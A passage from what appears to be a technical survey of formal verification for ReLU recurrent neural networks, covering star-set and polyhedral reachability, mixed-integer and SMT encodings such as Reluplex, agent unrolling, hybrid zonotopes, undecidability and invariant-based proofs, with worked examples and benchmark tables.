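At the second step, the algorithm multiplies both basis vectors by W. The results are the same, since W(1, 0) = (−1, 1) and W(0, −1) = (−1, 1). The two neurons have stored the positive and negative parts of x0, and the recurrent weights use only the difference between them, which is x0 itself. Adding the new input gives the same pre-activations for both stars:

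x0·(−1, 1) + x1·(1, −1) = (x1 − x0, x0 − x1).

Neuron 1 is again unstable, and each star splits where x1 = x0. Neuron 2 is then stable on every piece, because its pre-activation is the negative of neuron 1's. Four stars remain:

| Inputs | Active at step 1 | Active at step 2 | h(2) | Logits (y1, y2) | y2 − y1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 > 0, x1 > x0 | neuron 1 | neuron 1 | (x1 − x0, 0) | (x1 − x0, x0 − x1) | 2(x0 − x1) |
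| x0 > 0, x1 < x0 | neuron 1 | neuron 2 | (0, x0 − x1) | (x1 − x0, x0 − x1) | 2(x0 − x1) |
| x0 < 0, x1 > x0 | neuron 2 | neuron 1 | (x1 − x0, 0) | (x1 − x0, x0 − x1) | 2(x0 − x1) |
| x0 < 0, x1 < x0 | neuron 2 | neuron 2 | (0, x0 − x1) | (x1 − x0, x0 − x1) | 2(x0 − x1) |

Two neurons over two steps allow 16 activation patterns. Seven require both neurons to be active at the same step, which is impossible because their pre-activations have opposite signs. Another five require both to be inactive at some step. This happens only if x0 = 0 or x1 = x0, so these patterns occupy only lines or a single point. The four patterns in the table cover the rest of the plane. The network's output is continuous, so the formula in the last column also holds on the lines between the regions.

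The second logit minus the first is therefore 2(x0 − x1) for all real inputs. This difference is positive exactly when x1 is the smaller input and negative exactly when x0 is, so the network is right whenever the inputs differ. If they are equal, the logits tie and neither input is smaller. A program would check this by adding the conditions for an error, such as x0 > x1 and y2 ≤ y1, to each star. These two conditions contradict each other because y2 − y1 = 2(x0 − x1). The four cases together prove correctness on the whole input domain, which is the most demanding of the four kinds of property.

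The proof uses the coefficients as well as the outputs. The reachable outputs form the line y1 + y2 = 0, which doesn't show whether the output (1, −1) came from a pair whose first number is smaller, as it should, or from one whose second number is smaller. So a method that stores only the reachable outputs could not prove this network correct.

A small change to the network shows what a complete set of counterexamples looks like. Suppose neuron 1's recurrent weight on itself is −0.5 instead of −1. Nothing changes when x0 is negative. When x0 is positive, the pre-activations at the second step are (x1 − 0.5·x0, x0 − x1), and there is a new region, 0.5·x0 < x1 < x0, in which both neurons are active. There the logits differ by

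y2 − y1 = 3·x0 − 4·x1,

which is negative once x1 exceeds 0.75·x0, although x1 is still the smaller number. The network therefore gives the wrong answer whenever x0 > 0 and 0.75·x0 < x1 < x0. With inputs 4 and 3.5, for instance, it names the 4. This wedge contains every wrong answer, and it makes up about 2.3 percent of inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

The constraints that describe the wedge link the two inputs. Each input can be any positive number, but some pairs of positive numbers, such as (4, 1), are not counterexamples. Anyone who uses such a set, for example to generate new training data, has to draw whole sequences from it instead of picking each input separately.

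### Networks trained on a cognitive task

Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020) applied polyhedral reachability to much longer sequences in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, using a seven-neuron network over 110 time steps. The network performs a version of the random dot motion task, which neuroscientists use to study decisions. A person or an animal watches dots that move in random directions with a slight overall drift to the left or right, then looks in the direction of the drift.

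The network receives two inputs: the evidence, a noisy number whose average is positive for one direction and negative for the other, and a signal that switches from 0 to 1 when it is time to respond. The network waits for 10 steps, receives evidence for 50 and responds for 50. The inputs are constant during the wait, so the state at the end of it is a single known point, and the analysis covers the remaining 100 steps. The network counts as having chosen +1 if its last ten outputs are all at least 0.5, and −1 if they are all at most −0.5. Otherwise it has made no choice.

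Zhang and colleagues formalised three properties:

- **Strong evidence decides.** If every sample of evidence is above a positive threshold p, the network chooses +1, and if every sample is below a negative threshold p′, it chooses −1.
- **One spike doesn't decide.** If a single sample is below p′ and all the others are above p, the network still chooses +1, and the same holds with the signs reversed.
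- **The choice is steady.** The output doesn't jump by more than 1 between consecutive steps at the end of the trial. They defined this property but left testing it for later.

The first two properties bear on whether decision-makers add up evidence over time or react to single strong moments. Zhang and colleagues also state a version of the first property that restricts only the average of the samples. That version would be a better test of whether the network adds up its evidence, but their experiments use the version that restricts each sample.

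The algorithm stores both the half-spaces and the vertices of each polyhedron. At each time step, a mixed-integer solver finds which activation patterns occur on the current set. For each pattern, the algorithm adds the pattern's inequalities to the polyhedron, converts the resulting piece to vertices, multiplies them by the pattern's matrix, and converts the result back to half-spaces. In the paper's two-neuron example, the input lies between −1 and 1. Neuron 1 can switch off only if the input is at most −0.05, and neuron 2 only if it is at least 0.5, so they cannot both be off and only three of the four patterns occur. Before propagating a polyhedron further, the algorithm computes a rough box around the outputs that the polyhedron can lead to, and drops the polyhedron if the whole box is safe.

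To limit the number of polyhedra, Zhang and colleagues use counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard verification technique. Once there are more than 50 polyhedra, the program starts merging them, replacing all the pieces that came from the same polyhedron at the previous step with their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. The hull may include states that the network can't reach, so the program keeps the exact pieces from the step where merging began. At the end, it discards the polyhedra that lie entirely in the safe region. If one lies entirely in the unsafe region, the property is false, because a hull always contains some states that the network reaches. If one lies partly in each region, the program returns to the exact pieces behind it and propagates them exactly until there are again too many, before merging again. Each round replaces at least one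 approximation with exact pieces, of which there are finitely many, so the loop ends. A third variant looks for a polyhedral invariant and, if it finds one, doesn't need to follow the remaining steps of that phase.

**Results.** Zhang and colleagues tested the first property on 30 ranges of evidence, with a limit of 100 minutes per range and one processor thread. They compared their three variants with NNV's star sets, both exact and with an approximation that replaces many stars by a box. The table gives the number of ranges that each method decided. (For refinement, the paper gives a total of 25, although its three counts add up to 26.)

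| Ranges | Polyhedra | With refinement | With invariants | Exact stars | Approximate stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 simple | 19 | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| 8 hard, positive evidence | 4 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 hard, negative evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

We learn little about polyhedra from the first row, because "simple" here means that the rough boxes were enough. The other two rows show two ways an exact method can fail. On the hard positive ranges, the number of polyhedra grows very quickly, and merging or invariants help. On the hard negative ranges there are few polyhedra, but each one reaches about 100,000 facets (flat sides) within the first 15 steps. Stars answered these queries in half a second because they never compute the facets. Without facets, however, it is harder to merge sets or check whether one contains another, which is what refinement and invariants require. Invariants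 and exact stars together decided all 30 ranges, which no single method did.

The property held on 27 ranges and failed on three. All three lie around 0.001, the weakest positive evidence in the set, while the matching ranges around −0.001 passed. The network may be biased towards −1 when the evidence is very weak, which would explain this pattern. Some such bias is to be expected because training rewarded a guess over no answer.

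The 27 proofs show that the network is reliable when the evidence is steady, but they cover few of the noisy trials it is meant to handle. They assume that all 50 samples stay within a range such as 0.63 to 1.66, but in training the evidence had a standard deviation of 0.3 around its average. Even at the strongest average, 1.024, only about 3 in 1,000 trials stay within that range throughout. At the next strongest average, 0.512, practically none stay within the corresponding range.

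Spikes were harder. Of 48 cases, the invariant method decided 23 and exact stars decided 29. According to Zhang and colleagues, a spike pushes the states so far apart that it produces both many polyhedra and many facets.

These programs use ordinary floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors. Zhang and colleagues believe these errors, around 10^−8 in the mixed-integer solver, are insignificant. They also tried Spacer, a model checker that computes with exact fractions. It solved variants of the first property but took more than 20 hours.

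## How do mixed-integer and SMT solvers decide a property over a fixed number of steps?

Reachability methods first compute the states a network can reach and then compare them with the unsafe set, while constraint solvers do both at once. The user writes the network's equations for T steps, the allowed inputs and the negation of the property as constraints, and the solver searches for values that satisfy them all. Any solution contains an input sequence that violates the property. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the property holds for every allowed input sequence of length T.

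All the equations are linear except the ReLUs, each of which allows two cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that this makes even simple properties NP-complete to verify, so no known method is fast on every network. Mixed-integer solvers represent the choice between the two cases with a variable that must be 0 or 1. Reluplex-style SMT solvers postpone the choice as long as they can.

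### One ReLU as four inequalities

A mixed-integer linear program is a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let z be a neuron's pre-activation and y its output, and let the binary variable a be 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. The formula y = a·z won't do, because it multiplies two variables. But if z always lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0, four linear inequalities have the same effect:

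y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. Since y ≥ 0, z must be non-negative. The third inequality becomes y ≤ u, which already holds. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes 0 ≤ z − l, which is always true. Each value of a therefore gives one of the two straight pieces of the ReLU. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, since y = z or y = 0 describes it completely.

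This is the "big-M" encoding. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) use one large constant M for every neuron in place of u and −l, and their binary is 1 for an inactive neuron. The encoding is exact for any valid bounds. Bounds that are too wide only slow the solver down, but bounds that are too narrow exclude some of the network's real behaviour, so the solver could "prove" a false property.

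They cost time because of the way the solver searches. It begins by letting every binary take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program, called the relaxation. The two upper limits on y are then loosest together at a = (z − l)/(u − l), where they allow

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows outputs up to 0.5 with bounds of −1 and 1, and up to 50 with bounds of −100 and 100. The solver then uses branch and bound. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the original problem. If the solver finds a solution in which every binary variable is 0 or 1, that solution also solves the original problem. Otherwise, the solver picks a binary variable with a fractional value and repeats the procedure on two subproblems, one with that variable set to 0 and the other with it set to 1.

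A two-neuron example shows how loose bounds add to the solver's work. The neurons output max(0, x) and max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1, and the question is whether the outputs can sum to 1.2. They can't, because their sum is |x|, which is at most 1. With the tight bounds −1 and 1, the relaxation limits the sum to (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, so a single linear program rules out 1.2. With the looser bounds −2 and 2, the relaxation allows a sum of 2. Fixing the first neuron as active or as inactive still allows 1.5, so the solver has to fix both neurons and solves seven linear programs instead of one.

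### Encoding T steps

For a recurrent network, the user repeats the four inequalities for every neuron at every step, and each step's outputs enter the next step's pre-activations. A one-layer network with d neurons needs at most dT binaries and 4dT inequalities for T steps. Each assignment of the binaries is one sequence of activation patterns, so there are still up to 2^(dT) cases. The solver can discard many of them together whenever a relaxation has no solution.

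We need four binary variables to encode the two-neuron network that picks the smaller of two numbers, which we proved correct in the previous section with four star sets. The encoding requires finite bounds, so we restrict the inputs to the interval from −3 to 3. Mixed-integer solvers don't accept strict inequalities, so "x0 is larger than x1" becomes x0 ≥ x1 + 0.01. The solver then searches for inputs that satisfy these constraints and make the first logit at least as large as the second.

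The first relaxation has such a solution, with the inputs 0 and −0.01 and the hidden state (0, 1.5) after one step. It is spurious because the real network has the state (0, 0) after reading 0 and then gives the right answer. The solver therefore has to branch. Once it has fixed the relevant neurons, it reaches the same contradictions that ruled out an error in each of the four stars. This proof is slightly weaker than the earlier one because it covers only a bounded range of inputs that differ by at least 0.01.

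Control engineers have long used the same construction. In a mixed logical dynamical system, the next state is a linear function of the current state, the input, some binary variables and some auxiliary real variables, and linear inequalities connect all of these. A ReLU recurrent network has this form if the auxiliary variables are the neurons' outputs:

h(t+1) = y(t), with

y(t) ≥ 0, y(t) ≥ z(t), y(t) ≤ L_u a(t), y(t) ≤ z(t) − L_l (1 − a(t)), where z(t) = W h(t) + U x(t) + b

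and L_u and L_l are diagonal matrices of the neurons' upper and lower bounds. Heemels and his coauthors, whose work on equivalent models appeared in the first section, proved that mixed logical dynamical systems and piecewise-affine systems are equivalent under mild conditions, among them that states and inputs stay bounded. The one-neuron network that adds up its inputs violates this condition over unlimited time, since its state can reach 3t after t steps. Over five steps there is no difficulty, because the encoding can use a separate upper bound for each step: 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15.

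### SMT solvers postpone the choice

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a program that handles "and", "or" and "not" with one that handles arithmetic, in this case linear inequalities. The simplest way to encode a ReLU with input z and output y is as a disjunction: either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), the logical part may then try every combination of cases, with a separate linear problem for each.

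Reluplex instead adds the ReLU to the list of constraints that the numerical part understands. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs that keeps a current value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one after another. Reluplex stores z and y as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. It repeats these steps:

1. If a linear constraint or a bound is violated, it changes some values to repair it. If no repair is possible, the current case has no solution.
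2. If all linear constraints hold but some y differs from max(0, z), it changes y or z to make them agree. This may break a linear constraint again.
3. If it has already tried to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into an active and an inactive case.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with the two neurons from the example above, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the sum of their outputs. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give a sum between 0.5 and 1. All values start at zero, so the sum is too small and the algorithm raises it to 0.5. The sum no longer equals the two outputs added together, so the algorithm raises the first neuron's output to 0.5. That output no longer matches the neuron's pre-activation, so the algorithm sets the pre-activation to 0.5, and then the input x. The second neuron's pre-activation becomes −0.5, which is consistent with its output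 of 0. All constraints now hold, and the algorithm has found the input 0.5 without any splits.

Proving that there is no solution takes more work. Reluplex reduces this work by repeatedly deriving tighter bounds from its equations, since a neuron whose range no longer crosses zero needs no split. On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, splitting about 10 percent of the ReLUs often fixed all the others. For one property, Reluplex produced proofs for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The proofs took an average of 2.7 hours and 37,000 splits per network, far fewer than the 2^300 possible activation patterns.

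When a case turns out to be impossible, the solver identifies the assumptions that caused the contradiction. Suppose it has assumed that neuron 2 is active at step 1, neuron 5 is inactive at step 3 and neuron 1 is active at step 4, and that these assumptions lead to a contradiction. If the contradiction depends only on the assumptions about neurons 2 and 1, the solver records a conflict clause, which rules out that pair of assumptions whether or not neuron 5 is active. The solver can also use a conflict to decide how many splits to undo. Katz and colleagues describe a contradiction that appears after eight nested splits but already follows from the fifth, so the solver can undo the last three at once.

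*PICID* (2025) adds a more thorough version to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex. When Marabou proves a case impossible, this version keeps only the assumptions the proof needs, which gives shorter clauses that rule out more cases. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses from one query in the next. This is sound if both queries concern the same network and the new query's input and output sets lie inside the old ones, as when a user repeats a robustness check with a smaller ε. Adding a time step doesn't meet this condition, because it changes the unrolled network. Still, a clause that follows from the input constraints and equations of the first T steps alone would remain valid, since the longer problem contains all those constraints.

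*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) treats the SMT solver Reluplex as a form of branch and bound, like mixed-integer solvers. Any such method needs an order for visiting cases, a rule for choosing what to split, and a way to show that a case is impossible without splitting it further. A mixed-integer solver branches when the relaxation gives a binary variable a fractional value, whereas Reluplex branches when repairs to a ReLU keep failing. Tools now often combine the two approaches. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes a mode that simplifies the problem, tightens the bounds and then passes the result to the mixed-integer solver Gurobi.

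An early comparison by Katz and colleagues favoured Reluplex, which solved eight simple satisfiable queries about two of the collision-avoidance networks in 2 to 93 seconds each. Gurobi solved three of them in about a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five. Among general SMT solvers, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. But Lomuscio and Maganti, working independently on the same problem, judged this mixed-integer set-up much less efficient than their own, which easily handled more than 500 ReLUs. They couldn't test this directly because the data were not yet public. The comparison is therefore better evidence about one encoding from 2017 than about mixed-integer solvers in general.

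Mixed-integer and SMT solvers normally use floating-point numbers, so a rounding error could make them miss a real counterexample. Lomuscio and Maganti guard against this by allowing small deviations in the network's equations. The solver minimises the sum of these deviations and accepts a solution if the sum is at most 10^−6. Reluplex measures its accumulated error every 5,000 solver steps and recomputes its equations from the original ones if the error exceeds 10^−6. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness. A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier write out a proof whenever it finds no solution, so that a separate, trusted program can check it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) develops ways to make such proofs smaller and faster to check.

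### Unrolling a recurrent agent

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian et al., 2019) was the first paper to apply this approach to recurrent networks that act as agents. Its tool, RNSVerify, unrolls the network into a feedforward one, encodes it together with a piecewise-linear model of the environment, and passes the encoding to Gurobi. If the property fails, the tool returns a sequence of states and actions as a counterexample.

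A feedforward network receives all its inputs at the start, but the recurrent network needs the input for step 5 only at step 5. Until then, the unrolled network has to pass that input along from layer to layer. (These values must bypass the ReLU, which would otherwise set negative ones to zero.) Akintunde and colleagues compare two ways of doing this:

- **Input on start** multiplies every input by the matrix U in the first layer and passes on the results, which are d numbers per input.
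- **Input on demand** passes on the raw inputs, q numbers each, and multiplies each one by U when its turn comes.

The agent is meant to keep a pendulum upright. It has 16 hidden neurons and receives the pendulum's angle and angular velocity at each step. When the network is unrolled for eight steps, its first layer is 128 numbers wide with input on start and 30 with input on demand.

The question was whether the pendulum can lean more than an angle ε to the left after n steps if it starts upright or leaning slightly to the right. The table shows the problem size and the range of solving times on a laptop for four values of ε, from π/70 to π/10.

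| Steps | Variables, on start | Variables, on demand | Time, on start (s) | Time, on demand (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 0.05–0.20 | 0.06–0.25 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 0.37–7.2 | 0.18–5.4 |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 3.3–74 | 0.36–14 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 240–693 | 0.66–0.70 |

At eight steps, input on demand is at least 340 times faster, although its problem is a little under half the size. At two and three steps it is sometimes slightly slower. The very short times in the last column are probably for finding counterexamples rather than for proofs, because a solver can stop as soon as it finds one counterexample. With input on demand, the solving time falls sharply at 3 steps for ε = π/70, at 4 for π/50, at 5 for π/30 and at 8 for π/10. This pattern fits a pendulum that is falling to the left and passes the four limits one after another. Akintunde and colleagues report such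 a counterexample for the first of these cases, in which the agent keeps pushing the pendulum the way it is already falling. If this reading is right, the longest proof covers seven steps at ε = π/10, and it took 32 seconds with input on demand and 54 seconds with input on start.

The number of variables in both columns grows as the cube of the number of steps. One reason is that the agent bases each action on everything it has observed so far, and RNSVerify adds a new unrolled network for each action. A problem with eight steps therefore contains unrolled networks of every length up to eight, which repeatedly compute the same hidden states.

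*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) removes this duplication by introducing one set of variables for each hidden state and defining h(t) directly in terms of h(t−1) and the current input. The number of variables therefore grows only linearly with the number of steps. The encoding also works for networks with several recurrent layers and for environments in which the same action can have different results.

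In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) compute rough bounds for every neuron before calling the solver. They do this by passing intervals or linear bounds through the network, one time step after another. Sometimes these bounds already prove the property. If not, they show which neurons are stable and need no binary variable.

A small example in the paper shows why the solver is still necessary. At each step, the network reads two numbers x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, computes ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 + x2), and adds the first minus the second to a running total, which can't fall below zero. The second term is never smaller than the first, so the total stays at zero. The rough bounds treat the two terms as independent, so they allow the total to grow by 1 at every step and can't rule out a value of 3 after three steps. The mixed-integer program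 captures the dependence and proves that the total stays below 3. It also needs no binary variable for the second ReLU, because x1 + x2 is never negative.

Hosseini and colleagues compared the three methods on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft in wind. The agent has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons each, and the property limits the spacecraft's tilt after a given number of steps. They used their own implementation of the 2023 encoding and a time limit of 10,000 seconds. The ranges in the table cover three limits on the tilt.

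| Steps | RNSVerify (s) | 2023 encoding (s) | 2023 encoding with bounds (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 5.8–6.7 | 0.1 or less |
| 3 | 414–440 | 26–29 | 0.2–14.5 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 93–114 | 72–80 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

Avoiding the duplication made the solver about 100 times faster at five steps. The bounds helped most at the beginning, where they often proved the property by themselves. At ten steps they made the solver a further 3.5 to 4 times faster, which is less than the "order of magnitude" stated in the paper's abstract. All these results are for a piecewise-linear approximation of the environment, because the real equations of motion contain sines and cosines.

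### Hybrid zonotopes

A mixed-integer program answers one question about one set of inputs. Zhang and Xu use the same kind of constraints to describe the reachable set itself, in the form of a hybrid zonotope. This is the set of all points

c + G_c ξ + G_b s, subject to A_c ξ + A_b s = k,

where every entry of ξ can be any number between −1 and 1 and every entry of s is either −1 or 1. The columns of G_c are the continuous generators and those of G_b the binary generators. For any fixed s, the points form a single bounded polyhedron, much like a star set. With n binary generators, one hybrid zonotope can therefore hold up to 2^n polyhedra. The representation comes from research on mixed logical dynamical systems.

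One ReLU with a pre-activation z between −1 and 1 shows how it works. Split z into its positive part p and its negative part n, so that z = p − n and the output is y = p. Then let

p = (1 + ξ1)/2, n = (1 + ξ2)/2,

ξ1 + ξ3 − s = −1, ξ2 + ξ4 + s = −1.

If s = 1, the last equation requires ξ2 + ξ4 = −2, so both variables must be −1. This makes n zero and lets p take any value from 0 to 1, so the neuron is active. If s = −1, the first of the two constraints makes p zero in the same way, and the neuron is inactive.

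This description uses four continuous variables, one binary variable and two constraints. Zhang and Xu's construction adds four continuous generators, one binary generator and three constraints for each unstable neuron. The third constraint sets the neuron's pre-activation equal to the value computed by the preceding layers.

In the closed loop that Zhang and Xu study, the state and the input both depend on where the system started, so the Minkowski sum that the star-set algorithm uses would include pairs of states and inputs that cannot occur together. Zhang and Xu instead combine the state and input sets using the same variables ξ and s for both, which guarantees that every pair comes from a single starting state.

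The result is a set of pairs (x_1, x_t) that contains every starting state together with the state it leads to at step t. Restricting x_1 to a given set and reading off x_t gives the forward reachable set. Restricting x_t to an unsafe region and reading off x_1 gives the backward reachable set, which is all the starting states that lead into that region at step t. To check safety, a solver tests whether the forward set intersects the unsafe region. This check takes one mixed-integer program per step and is where the exponential search happens. Zhang and Xu recommend the forward direction for a simple verdict because it can begin with the small set of starting states, while the backward direction usually needs the set of pairs for the whole state space. The backward set is more useful after a check has failed, since it contains every starting state that causes the failure.

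The method needs bounds on every pre-activation. Computing the tightest bounds would take two mixed-integer programs per neuron, so Zhang and Xu use CROWN, a fast algorithm that gives valid but looser bounds. The reachable set remains exact with these looser bounds, as it does with the four inequalities above.

The user can also set a maximum number of binary generators. The program then ranks all unstable neurons, across all layers and time steps, by −l·u/2, the area of the triangle that the relaxation puts around the neuron's graph. The neurons with the highest scores keep their binary generators. For the others, s may take any value between −1 and 1, which turns the binary generator into a fifth continuous one. In the example above, this changes the two separate cases into the single condition p + n ≤ 1, with p and n non-negative. The computed set always contains the true set, and it shrinks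 or stays the same as the user raises the limit. It is exact once the limit reaches the number of unstable neurons.

Zhang and Xu tested this on two carts connected by springs and dampers. A recurrent network with 4 memory units imitates the carts, and one with 8 units imitates a controller that brings them to rest. The state consists of the carts' two positions and two velocities, and the starting states form a small four-dimensional box. The last four columns of the table are derived from the number of unstable neurons and do not count the generators and constraints needed for the starting set.

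| Step | Unstable neurons so far | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Constraints | Polyhedra at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 6 | 18 | 64 |
| 5 | 9 | 36 | 9 | 27 | 512 |

The 12 memory units are evaluated 48 times by step 5, so an encoding with one binary per evaluation would need 48 binaries instead of 9. With a limit of two binaries, the set for step 5 has 43 continuous generators and is a union of at most four polyhedra. It contains the exact set, as the theory guarantees, and is visibly larger.

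Zhang and Xu also chose a small unsafe region and computed all the starting states that reach it at step 5. Running the network from any of these states produces a complete unsafe trajectory. They give no running times, so the experiment shows that the method works on a very small system but not how long it takes. The sets are exact for the two networks, but they don't account for the difference between the networks and the carts and controller the networks imitate.

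## Can a property be proved for sequences of any length?

Some networks allow a property to be proved for sequences of any length, but no algorithm can do this for every network. Proving the property at individual lengths doesn't prove it for all lengths, because the result can change with length. When Tran and colleagues tested a small speaker-recognition network with exact star sets, one of the 25 input points failed the robustness test at length 5 but passed at lengths 10, 15 and 20. Another passed at 5 and 15 but failed at 10 and 20. A proof for all lengths needs a condition that, if true at one step, is also true at the next.

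### Why no algorithm works for every network

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with finitely many rules and an unlimited tape. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever halt. If a class of systems can simulate every Turing machine, then whether a system in the class ever reaches a given set of states is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question for every system in the class.

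Asarin, Maler and Pnueli used this argument in *Reachability analysis of dynamical systems having piecewise-constant derivatives* (1995). Their systems move in a fixed direction within each polyhedral region, and three variables are enough to make reachability undecidable. Siegelmann and Sontag had already shown in the early 1990s that recurrent networks can simulate Turing machines. Each unit in their networks is saturated-linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum and clips it to the range from 0 to 1.

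ReLU networks inherit the result because two ReLUs can do the clipping:

clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

For z below 0 both terms are zero, between 0 and 1 only the first is active, and above 1 the difference is z − (z − 1) = 1. Suppose a saturated-linear network follows s(t+1) = clip(A s(t) + c). Replace each unit by a pair of ReLU neurons, p for the first term and q for the second, so that s = p − q. Then

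p(t+1) = ReLU(A p(t) − A q(t) + c), q(t+1) = ReLU(A p(t) − A q(t) + c − 1).

This is an ordinary ReLU recurrent network with one layer, twice as many neurons and no input.

The tape has to fit into finitely many neurons, and it does so as two stacks of bits, one for each side of the machine's read head. A single number can hold a whole stack. If the bits are u1, u2, … with u1 on top, let

s = (2·u1 + 1)/4 + (2·u2 + 1)/16 + …

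In base 4, every digit of s is then 1 (for the bit 0) or 3 (for the bit 1). The stack 1, 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. The machine needs only a few operations on it:

| Operation | Formula | Result for s = 0.8125 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit | u = clip(4s − 2) | clip(1.25) = 1 |
| Remove the top bit | s ← 4s − 2u − 1 | 0.25, the stack 0 |
| Put a 1 on top | s ← s/4 + 3/4 | 0.953125, the stack 1, 1, 0 |
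| Test whether anything is left | clip(4s) | 1, so the stack isn't empty |

The stack is encoded with the digits 1 and 3 because a ReLU network can only compute continuous functions. With these digits, a stack with 0 on top gives at most 0.5 and a stack with 1 on top gives at least 0.75, so the function that reads the top bit can rise continuously from 0 to 1 between those values. With ordinary binary digits, it would have to jump from 0 to 1 at s = 0.5.

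Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, bring this closer to the questions that verifiers ask, which usually start from a box of states. Almost no point in a box is a valid encoding of a tape, and on the other points the imitation could do anything, including reaching the target by accident. A ReLU network can't repair these points first, because every continuous map from a box into the set of valid encodings is constant. Bournez and colleagues therefore add a number that starts at zero, becomes positive as soon as the network reads an invalid digit, and never returns to zero. The target set requires this number to be zero. With this addition, the question is undecidable over boxes even for a ReLU network only four neurons wide, applied repeatedly to its own output. Each application runs a deep network, not a single recurrent layer. With a limit on the number of steps,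 the question becomes decidable, though still hard.

The theorem rules out any algorithm that gives the right answer for every network, but it still allows sound methods that succeed on many networks and return no answer for others. If a network can violate a property, a complete solver that checks length 1, then 2, then 3, and so on will eventually find the violation. The difficulty is with networks that never violate the property, because this search never ends.

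The construction also needs unlimited precision, because each time the network removes a bit, it multiplies s and any error in s by 4. A standard 64-bit number can hold a stack of about 26 bits. A network on a real computer has finitely many states, so its reachability problem is decidable in principle, but 16 neurons with 32 bits each have 2^512 possible states. Trained networks may also behave much more simply than this one. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that the hardest cases do not occur if the network never increases distances between states.

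### Proof by invariant

The usual way to cover all lengths is to look for an invariant. The proof has four steps:

1. Guess a set I(t) of hidden states for each time t.
2. Check that the starting state is in I(0).
3. Check that one update takes every state in I(t), together with every allowed input, to a state in I(t+1).
4. Check that no state in I(t) violates the property.

Each check involves at most one update, so a solver works on a network of the original size whatever the sequence length. The third check can fail because the guess was too small, and the fourth because it was too large, so neither failure shows that the property is false.

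The two-neuron network that picks the smaller of two numbers shows how much depends on the guess. Let it go on reading numbers between −1 and 1 for as long as we like, and let s be the difference h1 − h2. The two pre-activations are x − s and s − x. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every z, the difference follows the rule

s(t+1) = x(t) − s(t).

The inputs 1, −1, 1, −1 give s = 1, −2, 3, −4, so |s| can reach t after t steps. No bounded set can be an invariant, because s can eventually leave it. The condition |s(t)| ≤ t is an invariant. It holds at the start, when s = 0, and if |s(t)| ≤ t, then |x(t) − s(t)| ≤ 1 + t, so it also holds at the next step.

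Another invariant of the same network, which doesn't involve time, is that at most one of the two neurons is non-zero. Their pre-activations always have opposite signs, so this holds for sequences of any length and inputs of any size, even though the state can grow without limit.

### Bounds that grow with time

RnnVerify, the tool of Jacoby and colleagues, automates the guessing. It gives every neuron a lower and an upper bound proportional to the number of steps so far:

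α_l·t ≤ h_i(t) ≤ α_u·t.

To check guessed bounds on the stored values, the method turns the recurrent network into a feedforward one, which Jacoby and colleagues call the snapshot network. The stored values become inputs limited only by those bounds, and the time t becomes another input. The SMT solver Marabou then searches for values within the bounds that an update would move outside them. If there are none, the bounds are an invariant, and Marabou uses the same snapshot network to check the property.

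For a network with one recurrent neuron, RnnVerify finds the slope α_u by binary search. It raises the slope when an update can break the bound and lowers it when the bound holds but is too weak to prove the property. When a layer has several neurons, their bounds depend on each other, so RnnVerify uses a mixed-integer program to find all the slopes together.

That program covers only time steps up to a maximum length T_max, which the user must supply. One of the examples from Jacoby and colleagues shows why the limit matters. It has two neurons and inputs between −3 and 3:

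h1(t+1) = ReLU(h1(t) + h2(t) − x(t))

h2(t+1) = ReLU(−h1(t) + h2(t) + x(t))

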